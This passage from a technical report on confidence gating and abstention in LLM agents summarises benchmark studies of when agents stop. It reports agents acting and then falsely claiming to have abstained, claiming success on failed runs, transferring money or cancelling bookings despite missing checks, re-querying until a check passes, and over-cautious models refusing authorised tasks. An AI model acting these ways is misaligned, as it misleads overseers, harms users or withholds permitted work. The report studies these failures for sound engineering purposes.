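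When errors cluster, fewer runs go wrong, but those runs may be harder for the gate to catch. The gate has three chances to stop a run with three wrong steps. If it misses each wrong step with probability 30%, and the misses are independent, it misses all three with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three steps use the same misread account number and look equally plausible, that probability can be as high as 30%.

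The example also assumes that only a stop can repair an error. Real agents retry failed calls and abandon bad ideas, so a run can still succeed after a wrong step. A low score may therefore correctly indicate an error in the current step but poorly predict the outcome of the run.

### From step scores to a trajectory score

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and observations on one task. To gate a finished run, the system needs one score for the whole trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine the uncertainties of the steps: adding them, taking the largest, averaging them with weights, or using only the last. Taking the largest uncertainty corresponds to taking the lowest confidence score, and adding negative log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. These rules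 can disagree, as two invented runs show.

| | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.99, 0.60, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Run B | 0.85, 0.86, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The minimum ranks run B first, and the other three rules rank run A first. Using the minimum makes sense if one bad step ruins the task. Using the last step makes more sense if the agent can recover, since run A may have corrected whatever was doubtful at its second step.

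*Propagation* methods try to account for how uncertainty at one step affects later ones. SAUP (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) computes a weighted sum of step uncertainties, Σ wₜuₜ, in which the weight wₜ depends on the agent's situation. Uncertainty about which account to debit can then count for more than uncertainty about how to word a greeting. UProp (Duan and colleagues, 2025) samples alternative decision paths and separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. If an agent is unsure which of two customers is writing, that uncertainty carries over to every later lookup, even a routine one.

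Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, propose a third method, RUPA, which links each step to the earlier events it depends on, such as a failed tool call or a repeated search, and passes uncertainty along those links. They compared the methods on τ²-bench (the customer-service benchmark that Advani used), command-line tasks and general research questions. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, the average AUROC was 0.559 for token entropy (the spread of the model's next-token probabilities), 0.588 for UProp, 0.595 for SAUP and 0.656 for RUPA. For Gemma4-26B, the averages were 0.711, 0.721, 0.761 and 0.780, in the same order. Propagating uncertainty raised the AUROC, but by less than switching from Qwen to Gemma did.

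Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) report less favourable results in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They tested five models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tool-use tasks: the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4 (a benchmark of calls to software functions) and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Their best rule modelled on SAUP averaged an AUROC of 0.434 on the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule, which used only the last step. They had to adapt SAUP to their data, so this is not a direct test of the original method.

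Token probabilities were unstable under any aggregation rule. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean over steps had an AUROC of 0.73, but the first step alone had 0.23, far below chance. For GPT-4o-mini, a minimum rule had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but only 0.24 on telecom tasks. Of the 240 combinations of token-based score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and for 21 of these the whole confidence interval was below 0.5. A gate using one of those 21 would do worse than stopping runs at random, so a team can't safely copy an aggregation rule from another task.

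### Agreement between reruns

Running the agent several times on the same task gives another signal, but trajectories are harder to compare than short answers because two good runs may reach the same result through different steps.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared one reference run with three reruns in several ways. Suppose the reference run looks up an order, checks the refund policy and issues a refund, while a rerun looks up the order, issues the refund and looks up the order again. The runs share two of the three kinds of action that appear in either, so their *action-set agreement* is 2/3. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in three positions, so a measure based on order gives 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Neither measure includes the details of each call, so two runs that refunded different amounts could still score 1. In a third approach, a separate language model judges whether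 the runs reached the same outcome. Checked against actual database states, this model was right about 88% of the pairs it judged equivalent, and it identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent.

The table gives the average AUROC of each family of signals over the models and datasets.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in actions | Three reruns | 0.705 |
| The model's assessment of its finished run | One call | 0.691 |
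| Same outcome according to a judge | Three reruns and three calls | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Agreement in the final message | Three reruns and a small classifier | 0.603 |

These averages use the best variant for each model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. This favours families with many variants over the judge, which had only one. The uncertainty was typically about ±0.10, so the top three are practically tied. Self-assessment takes much less compute than reruns.

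Agreement between runs was a poor predictor of success when most runs failed. On telecom tasks, where GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the judge's measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.342, which is worse than chance. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, which can agree as well as two successful ones.

In the ICML workshop paper *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) examined 8,000 runs by four larger models. Each model answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search and read ten short texts. The questions require facts from more than one text. With the best agreement measure for each model, the AUROC for detecting failures was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro.

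Mehta then simulated a gate that answers only if three runs give the same answer.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Gemini gained almost nothing from this gate, although its failures were the easiest to detect. The best signal of those failures was the number of different action sequences, but the gate compared only the answers. A majority vote among three runs, without abstention, improved accuracy by at most two points for any model. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, an agent took nearly the same actions in every run and still gave the wrong answer, which neither voting nor abstention can fix. On the hardest questions, about 30% of these consistent "errors" were correct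 answers that the grader rejected because their form differed, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Agreement partly reflects how hard a question is. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy disappeared for Claude and weakened for GPT-5 and Llama. This affects how we explain the signal much more than whether we can use it, because a gate that stops hard questions is still useful.

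Reruns are harder to use as a gate on a single step. Bouchard and Chauhan held the conversation fixed on airline tasks and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action. Agreement among those samples predicted the run's success with an AUROC of at most 0.588. In Mehta's data, agreement at the second step had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60. The stronger results need complete reruns. If an agent can change real records, those reruns have to happen in a sandbox, or it may repeat actions such as issuing a refund. *GraphACM* (2026), another study of agreement between runs, warns against using high agreement alone to authorise consequential actions.

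### Confidence halfway and at completion

An accurate forecast halfway through a run would make it possible to stop runs that are going to fail. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common uncertainty signals can provide such a forecast on long research tasks. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web and read pages for up to 80 steps. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times.

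The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and Li and colleagues also computed four signals from its token probabilities. They cut each run of at least 11 steps at every 10% of its length, starting at 0%, and measured how well the information up to that point predicted the final result.

The last stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at completion. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and every signal was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point. A live gate would be harder still, because nobody knows which step is the halfway point until the run ends.

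To see the effect on a gate, take 100 runs of which 62 fail, the average failure rate in the study, and stop every run with a confidence below 0.9. The published precision and recall imply roughly these results:

| Time of check | Runs stopped | Failures caught, of 62 | Successes stopped, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 93 | 60 | 33 |
| At completion | 53 | 47 | 6 |

The halfway gate catches nearly every failure, but only because it stops almost all runs. The gate at completion is far more selective, although 15 of the 47 answers it accepts are still wrong.

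Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals mainly to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidences of 70% and 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it tried the Nobel clue and to 55% when it combined the clues. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85%, 90% and then 95%. The early scores concerned searches that the agent later dropped.

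Judging by phrases such as "let me try a different approach", agents switched approach at least once in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. For one model on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the improvement.

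Path switching is probably only part of the explanation. Steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence. The wording of the prompt may matter too, because in their main prompt Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the task would succeed. The early signals remained weak when they tried two other prompts about the final answer, but they tested these on only one model and two benchmarks.

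Midway confidence was more useful on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The AUROC of stated confidence there was as follows.

| Model | 20% of the way | Halfway | 70% of the way | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues suggest that terminal commands change files and so limit what the agent can do next, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without lasting effects. Agents did switch paths less often on terminal tasks (50% of runs) than on BrowseComp (87%), but they switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam (37%), where early confidence was weak. The comparison is imperfect because the confidence results exclude short runs, which probably contain fewer switches. Another possible reason is that a terminal returns error messages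 and test results during the task, which give the agent better evidence about its progress.

On the same command-line benchmark, Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.594 for the propagation method RUPA with Qwen3.5-27B, while the same model's final stated confidence reached 0.85 in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different agent set-ups, but a new propagation method should at least outperform asking the model for its confidence at the end.

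### Restarting after a low final score

Li and colleagues then compared two existing ways to act on low confidence. AUQ checks the agent's stated confidence at every step. If it falls below 0.8, the agent pauses to reflect and make a new plan within the same run. BrowseConf-Neg lets the run finish. If the final confidence is below 0.9, the agent starts over and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

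Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three research benchmarks. Accuracy rose with each additional attempt. The confidence results suggest that restarting works better because a low score at completion usually means the run failed. Halfway through, stopping at a low score often interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and the agent may already be about to change direction by itself. A restart also clears a long history of unsuccessful searches, which may help whenever it happens.

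The experiment therefore compares two complete methods and can't isolate the effect of timing. Each restart also creates another opportunity for a wrong answer to pass the gate. In the 100-run example, 32 of the 47 accepted answers are correct. If every attempt at every question had those odds, unlimited restarts would raise accuracy from 38% to 68%, and the remaining 32% would be silent failures. Restarts would not help with questions that the agent keeps getting wrong with high confidence.

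Early detection may work better with a separate observer. Li and colleagues used a newer model, GLM-5.1, to monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the observer's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At completion, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 compared with the observer's 0.81. This small trial covered only one agent on one benchmark, but it suggests using an observer during the run and the agent's own confidence at the end.

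### Why results on τ²-bench are weaker

An AUROC of 0.85 at completion looks surprisingly high compared with results from customer-service tasks. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench and found that stated confidence scored between 0.52 and 0.69. In a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues on airline tasks, stated confidence scored 0.485 and sequence probability scored 0.205.

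Small samples account for part of the difference. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and a random score got 0.441 in Ma and colleagues' test. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of telecom tasks, so its AUROC there depends on a few failures. Simulated customers can also cause failures that the agent's confidence cannot reflect.

How scores are combined also matters. Oh and colleagues averaged them over all the steps. When Li and colleagues averaged stated confidence over whole runs, its mean AUROC on their research tasks fell from 0.85 to about 0.71. But Bouchard and Chauhan asked the model only once, at the end, for the probability that its run had succeeded, and its answers still scored only between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline tasks. They scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4, which also consists of tool calls, so neither averaging nor tool use fully explains the weak results.

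Much of the remaining difference probably depends on whether the agent can detect its failure. When a BrowseComp search fails, the agent can usually detect that some clues remain unmatched. A customer-service agent that misreads a refund policy gets no such signal, because the conversation looks ordinary and the database call succeeds. Over a third of the failed runs in Advani's study ended with a claim of success. Mehta's results also fit this pattern. The HotpotQA agents had to choose among ten supplied texts, so they could nearly always find a plausible answer, and their stated confidence scored only 0.48 to 0.55.

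It helps to first read a few dozen failed runs and check whether the transcripts contain any sign of the failure. If they don't, a gate needs outside information, such as a policy checker's result or the customer's confirmation. It also helps to test whether the gate's signal predicts failure better than the step number does. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not do so consistently.

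### When several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from robotics of a gate placed before an action. It describes KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls, choosing the wrong one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to select a set of plausible actions. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

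Suppose the planner scores the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.40 and a cup 0.10. The cut-off is 0.30, chosen on calibration examples so that the set of remaining options includes the correct action 95% of the time. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one. If the request had named the plastic bowl, its score might have been 0.95, and the robot would have acted. The robot can also use the set to word its question, which it could not do with only a single low confidence score.

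The 95% guarantee covers the robot and its helper together. If the correct action is in the set 95% of the time and the person always chooses it when asked, the pair act correctly at least 95% of the time. As with other marginal guarantees, the error rate can be higher when the robot acts alone, up to 10% if it does so half the time. Repeating the rule over 20 steps, with each step calibrated separately, gives no useful guarantee, since the 5% error bounds add up to 100%. Lin and colleagues point to later work that avoids this by calibrating all the stages of a pipeline together.

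### Where to place the gates

Two runs with the same chance of failure may not need the same treatment. Opening the wrong file takes a moment to correct, but an email to the wrong recipient can't be recalled. Lin and colleagues express the difference as an *intervention advantage*,

A = E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue],

where U is the usefulness of the result after all costs. Intervention makes sense when A is positive, which depends on what can still go wrong and how easily somebody can fix it, as well as on how likely failure is.

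Chow's rule often gives a negative threshold for steps that only read information. If a wrong search wastes 1 unit of money and a review costs 10, the threshold is 1 − 10/1 = −9, so the gate should never stop the search. For the refund in the earlier example, the threshold was 0.95.

In the 20-step example, a team can complete many more runs correctly by checking only at the end. If a single gate at completion stops 70% of wrong runs and 5% of correct ones, 63% of all runs would finish correctly, 10% would finish silently wrong, and 27% would be stopped. When every step has a gate and a stop ends the run, only 24% finish correctly. The error rate among finished runs is similar, at 14% for the single gate and 12% for the 20 gates. The single gate avoids 19 opportunities for a false stop, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is also more accurate at the end of a run.

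Any action that cannot be undone needs its own gate before it takes effect, because a final gate at the end of the task is too late to stop a payment made at step 12. The action's gate should check the facts behind the action as well as the form of the call, since a correctly formed refund can still go to the wrong customer. Where the software allows it, the agent can prepare emails, payments and database changes as drafts and release them together after the final gate, so that this gate can still stop them.

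There is less evidence for gates before single actions than for gates at completion. Most of the agent studies tested whether a signal predicted the outcome of the whole run, and the searches in Li and colleagues' experiments had no permanent effects. Subramani and colleagues trained probes on individual tool calls, which is closer to what a payment gate would have to do. A team building one should label a sample of proposed payments as right or wrong and measure the signal against those labels, because a signal that predicts success for the whole run may still miss a wrong payment.

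## Making a stop that the rest of the pipeline can handle

When a gate stops a refund, the customer is still waiting and the agent is partway through its task. The program or person that takes over needs a record of the stop, its cause and what the agent had already done. A confidence threshold provides none of this, so the builder has to include it in the result the gate returns.

### A result that code can recognise

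Suppose one model looks up deliveries and another writes to customers. The first can't confirm a date and returns "I couldn't verify the date, but parcels usually take three days." The second treats this sentence as ordinary material for a reply and may tell the customer that the parcel will arrive in three days. The invented Hugging Face crisis in Wu's digest arose in much the same way.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the form of a failure matters. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and most runs contained one injected fault. Some faults returned an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter name). Others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

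In Kraishan's tests, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. A language model judged from the agent's text whether the agent had noticed a problem, and it agreed with a human coder 86% of the time. Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within half a percentage point of each other, although each error called for a different response. The agents therefore seem to have reacted mainly to the presence of an error message. Kraishan did not test refusals written as prose, but such a refusal arrives through the same channel as a successful result.

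The remedy is a *typed result*, a data structure with a field that marks it as either an answer or an abstention. An abstention has no answer field, so the receiving code can't pass one along by mistake. A refund agent's typed result might look like this.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Abstention | Lets code branch without interpreting any text |
| Reason | Missing information: which item | Selects the next step |
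| Score and threshold | 0.62 against 0.95 | Helps staff rank cases and engineers adjust the gate |
| Withheld output | Refund 120 for the grey coat | Gives a reviewer a starting point |
| State reached | Order read, no payment sent | Shows where to continue and what not to repeat |

The reason matters most for the next step. Low confidence is one reason, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe three others:

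- *Missing information* means that the agent lacks something the next operation requires. If a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs, the payment tool has no valid employee number.
- *Unverified state* means that the agent can't confirm a fact on which the next step depends, such as whether a server has restarted.
- *No authority* means that nobody with the right to do so has approved this particular action.

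These three conditions come from the requirements of the operation, so they can stop a call even when the model is confidently wrong about it. Ordinary code can check for missing fields and query the state of a server. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian checked authority with a separate language model that read the conversation and judged whether the user had approved the action. The checker couldn't read the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for a misled agent to mislead the checker too.

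Their software returned stops with fixed labels. The label for a missing field, for example, was followed by the field's name. But to score a run, they looked for the label in the first line of the agent's reply, which works only if the agent repeats it. In a live pipeline, the harness should send the abstention straight to the code that chooses the next step. They also recommend logging each stop with the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery attempted and its outcome. Without this log, an operator may not be able to tell a deliberate stop from a crash.

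### One refund from stop to resolution

A customer buys a green coat for 80 and a grey coat for 120 in one order, then writes, "The coat doesn't fit, please refund it." The agent proposes to refund 120 for the grey coat. Before the call reaches the payment system, the harness finds that two items match the request and that the proposal's score of 0.62 is below the threshold of 0.95.

The harness stores the proposal and returns the abstention in the table. Two checks have failed, and the more specific one should determine the route, because a score of 0.62 doesn't show what would raise it. The routing code therefore sends the customer this question: "Which coat would you like us to refund, the green one (80) or the grey one (120)?" Resampling might have produced the grey coat five times out of five, which would have raised the score without showing which coat the customer meant.

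The customer chooses the grey coat. The agent proposes the same refund, now with a score of 0.97, which passes the confidence gate. But this shop lets the agent refund only up to 100 without approval, so the harness returns a second abstention, with "no authority" as the reason. An employee receives the order, the customer's two messages and the exact refund amount, and approves the refund. The approval covers only a refund of 120 for the grey coat on this order, so the agent would need a new approval if it later changed the amount.

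The harness now sends the payment with a unique request number, and the connection times out. The money may or may not have moved. This is an unverified state, so the harness does not let the agent try again. The harness instead searches the payment records for the request number, finds a completed refund and closes the task. If the search had found nothing after a few attempts, the harness would have sent the case to an employee with a note that a payment might be pending.

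### Choosing the next step

The right response to a stop depends on what could change the outcome.

| Response | Suitable when |
|---|---|
| Resample | The score is low, earlier samples disagree, and the call only reads information |
| Gather evidence | A document, test or database query can settle the question |
| Use another model | The second model tends to make different errors, and its output passes through a gate too |
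| Ask the user | The user has the missing fact or the authority to approve |
| Hand to a person | An error would be costly and no automatic check can settle the matter, or only staff can approve |
| End the task | No available tool can do it, or the attempts have run out |

Resampling is the easiest response to automate and to overuse. Suppose a gate catches 70% of wrong outputs and the model gets a particular input wrong every time. A single wrong output passes 30% of the time, but if the gate's misses are independent, the chance that one passes within three attempts is 66% (1 − 0.7³). Restarting a whole run, as in the experiment on research agents, carries the same risk. The harness should count attempts because agents don't reliably limit their own retries. In Kraishan's runs, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, usually with changed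 arguments.

Retrying a tool call helps if the fault is brief. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested a harness that sends every call twice and uses the second response. On multi-step tasks with a fault that occurred only once, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with this harness, compared with 47.6% when it repeated only calls that had failed a check. In a separate test where the fault persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong, about the same as with no protection. Sending every call twice also duplicated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so automatic retries should be limited to calls that are safe to repeat.

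Gathering evidence can also turn a stop back into a silent failure. In the same study, one version of the harness responded to a suspect count by recalculating it through a different sequence of queries. It recovered the true count in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was designed for. The researchers then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks. The repairing harness returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and 49 of the wrong counts were labeled as verified. A harness that withheld suspect counts returned fewer of both, with 41 correct and 53 wrong. A second calculation is useful evidence only if the original fault doesn't affect it too.

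A question to the user should name the missing fact and the action that will follow, as the question about the two coats does. A person who takes over needs to know what the agent tried, which condition it couldn't meet and what decision remains. Questions and handoffs both take someone's time, which limits how often a pipeline can stop.

### Do agents stop when they should?

A harness can check only the conditions that somebody wrote down. For the rest, it depends on the agent to recognise that it should stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents have a *compliance bias*, an incentive to proceed even without the necessary information or permission. They trace this bias through three stages of development.

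In training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, so the model learns to produce them. Benchmarks also give agents little reason to check their work. In AgentBench's database tasks, the score depends on the final contents of a table, so an agent that guesses the right record number scores as well as one that checks it. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, limits the number of steps, so an agent that stops to check may run out before it finishes. After release, companies track completion rates and the number of turns, and both look worse when an agent asks questions.

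This applies Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing on tests to actions. It is plausible, but it identifies an incentive without measuring its effect. Some scoring rules also reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian themselves cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, higher than GPT-4o.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour directly with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and an agent should act on one and abstain on the other. For example, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the task that calls for abstention, the file's metadata gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

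An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Random behaviour can't score above 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in four agent harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of tasks and abstained correctly on 65.4%, while Opus's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1%.

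The average score was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when two sources contradicted each other. This resembles Kraishan's result, since an agent can tell that a tool is missing by reading a list, but has to compare the contents of two sources to notice a contradiction.

When the agents should have abstained, they behaved in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, they withheld the action and refused or asked a question.
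- In 19.7%, they carried on without objecting.
- In 17.8%, they withheld the action but didn't report a problem.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then claimed to have abstained.

The third group did no direct harm, but a pipeline that relied on the agent's text would miss the stop. The fourth group is the most dangerous because the agent's account of what happened is false. The "state reached" field should therefore come from the harness's log of tool calls, never from the agent's summary.

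Several agents took irreversible steps when they had reason to abstain. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing this out. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

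In tasks where the problem emerged during the run, 74% of these failures came after a tool result had already revealed it. Agents refused about as often on tasks that involved changing records (63.0%) as on tasks that asked only for information (62.0%).

The benchmark has some weaknesses. Language models generated the tasks and environments, and each agent attempted each task only once. GPT-5.4 judged the agents' replies even though it was one of the models under test. However, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 196 of 200 replies. The correct answer is also debatable in the high-stakes tasks, some of which only increase a quantity from one to ten. A user who wants ten would consider a request for confirmation a false stop.

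### Instructions to stop

The easiest way to make an agent more cautious is to change its prompt. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 12 models on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Each of its 144 tasks omits important information. In one, the user asks to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

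One prompt told the agent that it could quit. A stricter prompt required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. The exception was when it could safely gather more information first. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the stricter prompt with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention quitting.

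| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| Mean of 12 models | 25% | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

On average, safety rose by 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. (The workshop abstract of *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reports a 46% safety gain, which is about the average of the models' percentage changes.) Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Agents seem to need explicit conditions for stopping, and the open models mostly ignored even those.

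The safety gain comes partly from the scoring. An agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full 3 points, so quitting at once guarantees a perfect safety score. If every quit by Claude 4 Sonnet scored 3, those tasks alone would account for 2.17 of its 2.22 points. The small loss of helpfulness is also hard to generalize. Every task had a gap in its instructions, so the study doesn't measure how often the prompt causes false stops on fully specified tasks.

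Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on 120 requests that they should block or pause and 24 that the user had clearly authorised. When prompted to proceed efficiently, GPT-4o stopped 53.3% of the requests it should have stopped and completed 79.2% of the authorised ones. A mild request to avoid guessing and make sure the user wanted to proceed raised correct stops to 83.3%, but GPT-4o then completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures with the same request, so the effect of an instruction has to be measured for each model.

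The Claude models were already too cautious under the first prompt, completing 25% to 29% of the authorised tasks, so the pressure to proceed does not affect every model equally. Results were more consistent with checks in the harness, where all seven models stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of the hazardous requests and completed 75% to 91.7% of the authorised tasks. Some of the improvement in completed tasks may come from an extra sentence in that version's prompt telling the agent not to ask for confirmation twice.

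The experiment on silent tool faults in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* shows that a blunt instruction can go badly wrong. Agents asked an API how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the API returned a normal-looking but usually wrong number, for example because it ignored one of the conditions.

A simple sum can expose such a fault. If a catalogue has 90 liver samples, the number from women and the number not from women must add up to 90. An API that ignores the condition about sex returns 90 for both queries, which add up to 180 instead. The researchers tried several ways of using this check with three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

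| Method | Wrong answers in faulted runs | Correct answers on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.2% | 92.1% |
| Model told to run the check itself | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Harness runs the check and warns the model | 42.8% | 71.8% |
| Warning plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 27.8% | 78.7% |
| Harness accepts only checked counts, but leaves the rejected count visible | 33.9% | 92.6% |
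| Harness withholds the rejected count | 0.5% | 98.1% |

Telling the models to check the results themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers, but it also eliminated most of the correct ones, probably because the models refused to answer most questions. If 100 of 1,000 tasks had a faulty tool, the instruction would prevent about 66 wrong answers on those tasks and lose about 645 correct answers on the other 900. It would then make sense only if a wrong answer did roughly ten times as much harm as a lost correct one.

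A warning with permission to abstain is a better compromise on average, preventing about 42 wrong answers and losing about 121 correct ones. But the results depend heavily on the model. Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3% of faulted runs, Terra in 35.9% and Luna in 45.1%. The seven open models in the study ranged from 0% to 59%. A general prompt to be cautious, without a failed check to act on, had almost no effect on these open models. Kraishan also found that prompting two Claude models to check every tool result did not improve detection.

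The last two rows of the table differ in whether the agent can still read the rejected number. When open models could read it, some kept sending new queries until one passed the check, and individual models gave wrong answers in up to 24.8% of faulted runs. When the harness withheld the number, no open model did so in more than 4%. A system that abstains should therefore store the withheld output where a reviewer or a later check can read it but the agent working on the task cannot.

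Withholding the number stops the agent from reporting it, but the user rarely gets a correct answer instead. In the faulted runs, the open models answered "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time and gave the correct count 2.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% without protection. The harness also misses faults that leave the sum unchanged. In the test with six new kinds of fault, all 53 wrong counts it released had passed the check.

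## Checking the gate when the data change

A gate's threshold comes from labelled examples collected before the gate went live. Later, customers ask about new products, the company updates the model, or a tool starts returning results in another format. A *distribution shift* is any such difference between the data used to tune a gate and the data it receives in use. The gate keeps comparing scores with the old threshold, so it gives no warning when it fails.

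### Three ways a gate can break

A shift in the data can lower the model's *base accuracy*, which is its accuracy with no gate. It can also make the confidence signal worse at ranking correct outputs above wrong ones. Or it can change the scores themselves, so that outputs scored 0.95 are correct less often than before, even though base accuracy and the ranking haven't changed.

The gate in the 1,000-case table accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the questions get harder and the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, but these acceptance rates stay the same. The gate now accepts 585 correct outputs and 105 wrong ones. Selective risk has doubled to 15.2%, although the threshold and the AUROC are unchanged. The table adds invented examples of the other two failures.

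| Change | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 78% | 7.7% |
| Base accuracy falls | 585 of 650 | 105 of 350 | 69% | 15.2% |
| Ranking worsens | 680 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 78% | 12.8% |
| Scores rise | 760 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 86% | 11.6% |

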